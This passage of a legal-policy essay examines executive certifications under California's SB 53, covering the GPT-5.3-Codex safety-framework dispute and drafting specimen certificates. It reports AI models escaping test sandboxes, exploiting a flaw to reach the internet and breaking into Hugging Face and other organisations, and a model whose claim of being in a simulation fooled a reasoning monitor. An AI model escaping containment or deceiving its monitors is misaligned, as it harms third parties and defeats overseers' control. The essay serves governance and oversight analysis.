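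- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, and the omission misleads a reasonable reader. A company might call its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagreed.

A company can leave out some contrary evidence. For example, if six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company can call the practice lawful without mentioning those doubts.

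Suppose an officer writes, "We believe the catastrophic risk from internal use is low." By this reasoning, the statement would be misleading if nobody had assessed the risk, and probably also if the head of safety had warned in writing that it was high. It would not be misleading just because one engineer disagreed with the rest of the safety team.

Much of this would probably carry over to SB 53, whose good-faith exception protects only statements that were both sincere and reasonable. Courts have already extended *Omnicare* beyond registration statements, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit applied it to the general rule against securities fraud. But the case interprets a federal law that protects investors, so a California court could read SB 53 differently.

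Kagan also reasoned that investors expect more care in a registration statement than in an offhand remark. A quarterly summary for a state office is a formal document too, so officials can reasonably expect the company to have done some work before calling a risk low, and more than they would expect behind an executive's remark on a podcast.

In practice, the missing facts are hard to find. Investors who rely on *Omnicare* have to identify specific facts that the company left out. In Omnicare's case, they could point to the government's lawsuits. A state official who reads that a risk is low has no way to know about the head of safety's warning unless an employee reports it.

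### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures. OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and therefore California law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

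OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it wasn't certain the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out.

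If a model is High in cybersecurity, the framework's table of safeguards requires "large-scale internal deployment" to have protections "against misalignment" that meet OpenAI's High standard. A misaligned model is one that works against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project argued that the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and that OpenAI didn't appear to have met it.

OpenAI's reading relies on the neighboring column, which describes the risk that a model could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both capabilities. It also wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the necessary autonomy.

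The framework's text gives some support to both sides. The column listing OpenAI's obligations mentions no second condition, which favors the Midas Project. But elsewhere the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in any area. This supports the other side, because the entry would be partly redundant if a High rating in cybersecurity were enough on its own.

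Critics disagreed about how clear the wording was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but noted that long-range autonomy might be the crucial factor. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi found the passage unambiguous and believed OpenAI had violated it.

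Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it's uncertain whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. As thezvi pointed out, the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy. The system card describes test results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. None of this proves that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, which is roughly how the framework defines the capability.

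The allegation depended mainly on what OpenAI's own rule meant, because the two sides disagreed much less about what the company had done. OpenAI disclosed that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment safeguards.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public since.

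A court would have no obvious rule for settling the disagreement, because a safety framework is neither a contract nor a criminal law. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it and tend to interpret an unclear criminal law in favor of the defendant. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu*, a False Claims Act case, suggests a better approach. The Court held that a company's state of mind depends on what it believed when it made its claims, not on whether its lawyers could later find a reasonable interpretation.

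Investigators could therefore ask how OpenAI's staff understood the table before the release. If the safety team was planning in January to build the safeguards for any model rated High, the later claim of ambiguity would look like an excuse. If the team had always assumed that both capabilities were required, OpenAI would have a strong defense. The system card says the company "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, so investigators would also want to know who noticed and when.

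A required signature would probably have changed little, because an officer who accepted OpenAI's interpretation could have sincerely certified compliance, and the Midas Project could still have called the certificate false.

### Writing a rule that is hard to break

A company that writes its own standard can also make it vaguer. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for meeting its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safety measures and describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as partly "a holistic judgment." An officer could honestly certify compliance with such terms in almost any circumstances.

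Anthropic keeps one framework for legal compliance and treats its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This lets a company try stricter practices without risking a fine each time it falls short. But the most precise promises may then end up in the document that the law doesn't enforce. Lying about them could still violate SB 53's ban on false statements about risk management.

The separation also affects the February dispute, because Nolan's article treated the commitments in the *Preparedness Framework* as binding under California law. If OpenAI had designated another document as its SB 53 framework at the time, it would have a second defense.

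California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI promised to clarify the disputed wording in a later version. A company that considers such a change a clarification may believe it hasn't modified anything, even if critics think it has removed a safeguard.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader problem with self-written rules in its title. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group and still truthfully claim to have followed the framework. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

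The argument over OpenAI's wording resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy because they had reportedly operated independently for days. Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development.

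But one part of that threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels." Johnston conceded that this left room for dispute, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI didn't answer *Fortune*'s questions about whether the models had met the Critical standard. If it's unclear whether a model crossed a threshold even after a real attack on another company, an officer's certificate about that threshold would be very hard to disprove.

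### What could an officer have certified on July 22?

Records of fact avoid much of this argument over wording, but an officer can still get them wrong when nobody at the company knows the truth. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environments it was using, knew.

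The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for them on July 23 and found all three the next day. Suppose the law had required its chief technology officer to sign a statement about these tests on July 22:

| Possible statement | Was it true? | Could the officer have signed in good faith? |
|---|---|---|
| "No model in our isolated tests had internet access." | No | Sincerely, but perhaps not reasonably without a check |
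| "We told the models in these tests that they had no internet access." | Yes | Yes, though it could mislead a reader about the actual connection |
| "I know of no model that reached the internet from an isolated test." | Yes, if nobody had told the officer otherwise | Yes, but it reveals little |
| "We have not confirmed that our partner's test environments are offline." | Apparently yes | Yes, and officials would have learned about the gap |

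The first statement is the hardest to assess under SB 53. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking the possible internet connections and monitoring the test logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. An officer who relied only on the partner's assurance might therefore struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

The signing date also matters. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Before then, an officer might reasonably have trusted that a supposedly isolated test was isolated. Signing the same statement on July 22 without checking would have been harder to defend, because the disclosure prompted Anthropic's review.

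According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They then moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. In an August multistate letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticized OpenAI for having "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure and isolated.

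A duty to confirm is sensible, but it can't require the officer to be right. Trying to open a website might have exposed the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests, but it would not have revealed an unknown flaw in OpenAI's software. An OpenAI officer could have commissioned a competent attack on the test environment that found nothing, reasonably certified that the environment was isolated, and still been wrong.

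### Certifying the search instead of the total

Anthropic's later statements show why the wording of a factual record matters. In July, the company reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had identified three incidents. In August, it found a fourth incident it had missed. The July statement was still true because it described what a particular review had found, but a certification that there were three incidents in total would have been false.

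Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. An officer could certify that result with some confidence, though an auditor might ask how often Claude misses an incident involving another Claude model.

A certificate stating that "our monitoring detected no attacks" could be true even though an attack had taken place. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this as true.

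Anthropic also withdrew its July judgment that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It had made that judgment because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

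The July judgment would probably have survived a legal challenge because Anthropic had explained its evidence, presented the post as its current understanding and promised to update it. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, readers who know the basis for an opinion are less likely to be misled by it.

### OpenAI's testable claims

OpenAI was much more specific in its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* than in its framework. The company wrote that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

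An inspector could test both claims. For the first, they could choose training machines at random, try to reach an outside website from each one, and search the network logs for past connections. For the second, they could order halts without warning and time them. If one halt in 20 took longer than 35 seconds, an inspector who timed 59 random halts would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one slow one.

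These claims could still be misunderstood. "Training" might not include evaluations or everyday use by staff, and the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an evaluation. Stopping a model's output may not stop a program the model has already launched. It's also unclear whether 35 seconds is a maximum or a typical figure. A certificate could settle this by stating which jobs the limit covers and how many drills exceeded it.

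A true claim about how quickly a system can halt its models doesn't establish that it is fast enough. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. If they took four hours, the models would have performed about 40 actions during a 35-second delay in halting them. Whether that delay is acceptable is a matter of judgment, but officials can judge more easily if they know the halt time.

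### Two specimen certificates

The two certificates below are invented examples. The first resembles what a cautious lawyer might draft.

> **Illustration A: vague certificate**
>
> A1. The company takes the risks of internal AI use seriously.
>
> A2. It maintained appropriate safeguards and complied with its frontier AI framework in all material respects.
>
> A3. To the best of my knowledge, internal use poses no significant catastrophic risk.

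The second covers the same subject with claims that someone could check.

> **Illustration B: precise certificate for July 1 to September 30**
>
> B1. Annex 1 lists every model our staff used internally and the systems each model could change.
>
> B2. No model had a working internet connection in any environment we designated as isolated, including those our partners operate. Annex 2 gives the date and result of each connection test.
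>
> B3. Our security team logged three cases in which a model disabled, bypassed or deceived our monitoring, including during tests. The logs cover 90% of the computing time used internally.
>
> B4. I read the full record of these cases on October 5 and questioned the head of security about them.
>
> B5. I believe the catastrophic risk from internal use is low. Annex 3 gives my reasons and the strongest written objection I received from staff.

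An enforcer would have very different prospects with each clause:

| Clause | Who would know? | What record would refute it? | What state of mind could an enforcer prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody, in any definite sense | Almost none | Practically none |
| A2 | Safety and legal staff, who may disagree | Internal messages showing that staff knew of a breach | Knowledge, if the signer had read them |
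| A3 | Only the signer knows what they believed | A message in which the signer called the risk serious | Knowledge, but only with such a message |
| B1 | Engineers who manage the models | Computing or access records for an unlisted model | Knowledge, if the signer used the model or approved its use |
| B2 | Network engineers and the partners | A log of an outside connection, or a failed test | Knowledge, if someone reported the connection; otherwise perhaps carelessness |
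| B3 | The security team | A fourth case in the log, or usage data showing lower coverage | Knowledge, if the signer had seen the fourth case |
| B4 | The signer and the head of security | File-access records, or the head of security's testimony | Knowledge, since the clause describes the signer's own conduct |
| B5 | The signer and any staff who objected | A stronger objection that the signer received and left out | Disbelief, or knowledge of the omitted objection |

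Clause A2 has the same problem as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, with two more vague terms, "appropriate" and "material." Clause A3 resembles the judgment in B5 but gives no basis for it. If a memo from the head of safety surfaced later, the signer of A3 could say that it hadn't changed their mind, while the signer of B5 would have to explain why it wasn't in Annex 3.

Clause B2 would have been false if Anthropic's officer had signed it on July 22. But the officer would first have needed test results for Annex 2, and producing them would probably have exposed the open connection. The clause covers only environments that the company meant to isolate, because internet access is sometimes intentional. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in a separate test that the UK AI Security Institute ran.

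Clause B3 depends most on definitions. It counts cases during tests, so a company can't leave out an evasion because it happened in an evaluation, but "deceived" still requires some judgment. The clause would also miss an attack on another company if the model did not interfere with its developer's monitoring. A regulator could add a definition to cover such attacks, and OpenAI has proposed one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It covers conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

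A false statement under clause B4 is the easiest to prosecute because the signer can't plausibly be mistaken about having read the record two days earlier. But an officer could read the whole record without understanding it, so a regulator should be free to ask the officer about the three cases.

The precise certificate also leaves more room for honest mistakes. If its annexes contain 40 separate entries and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 33%. Few executives would sign it if every error could lead to prosecution, and their lawyers would recommend something closer to Illustration A. A law that requires this much detail therefore needs to exempt trivial errors and reasonable mistakes from liability, and let the signer correct an entry when new evidence appears.
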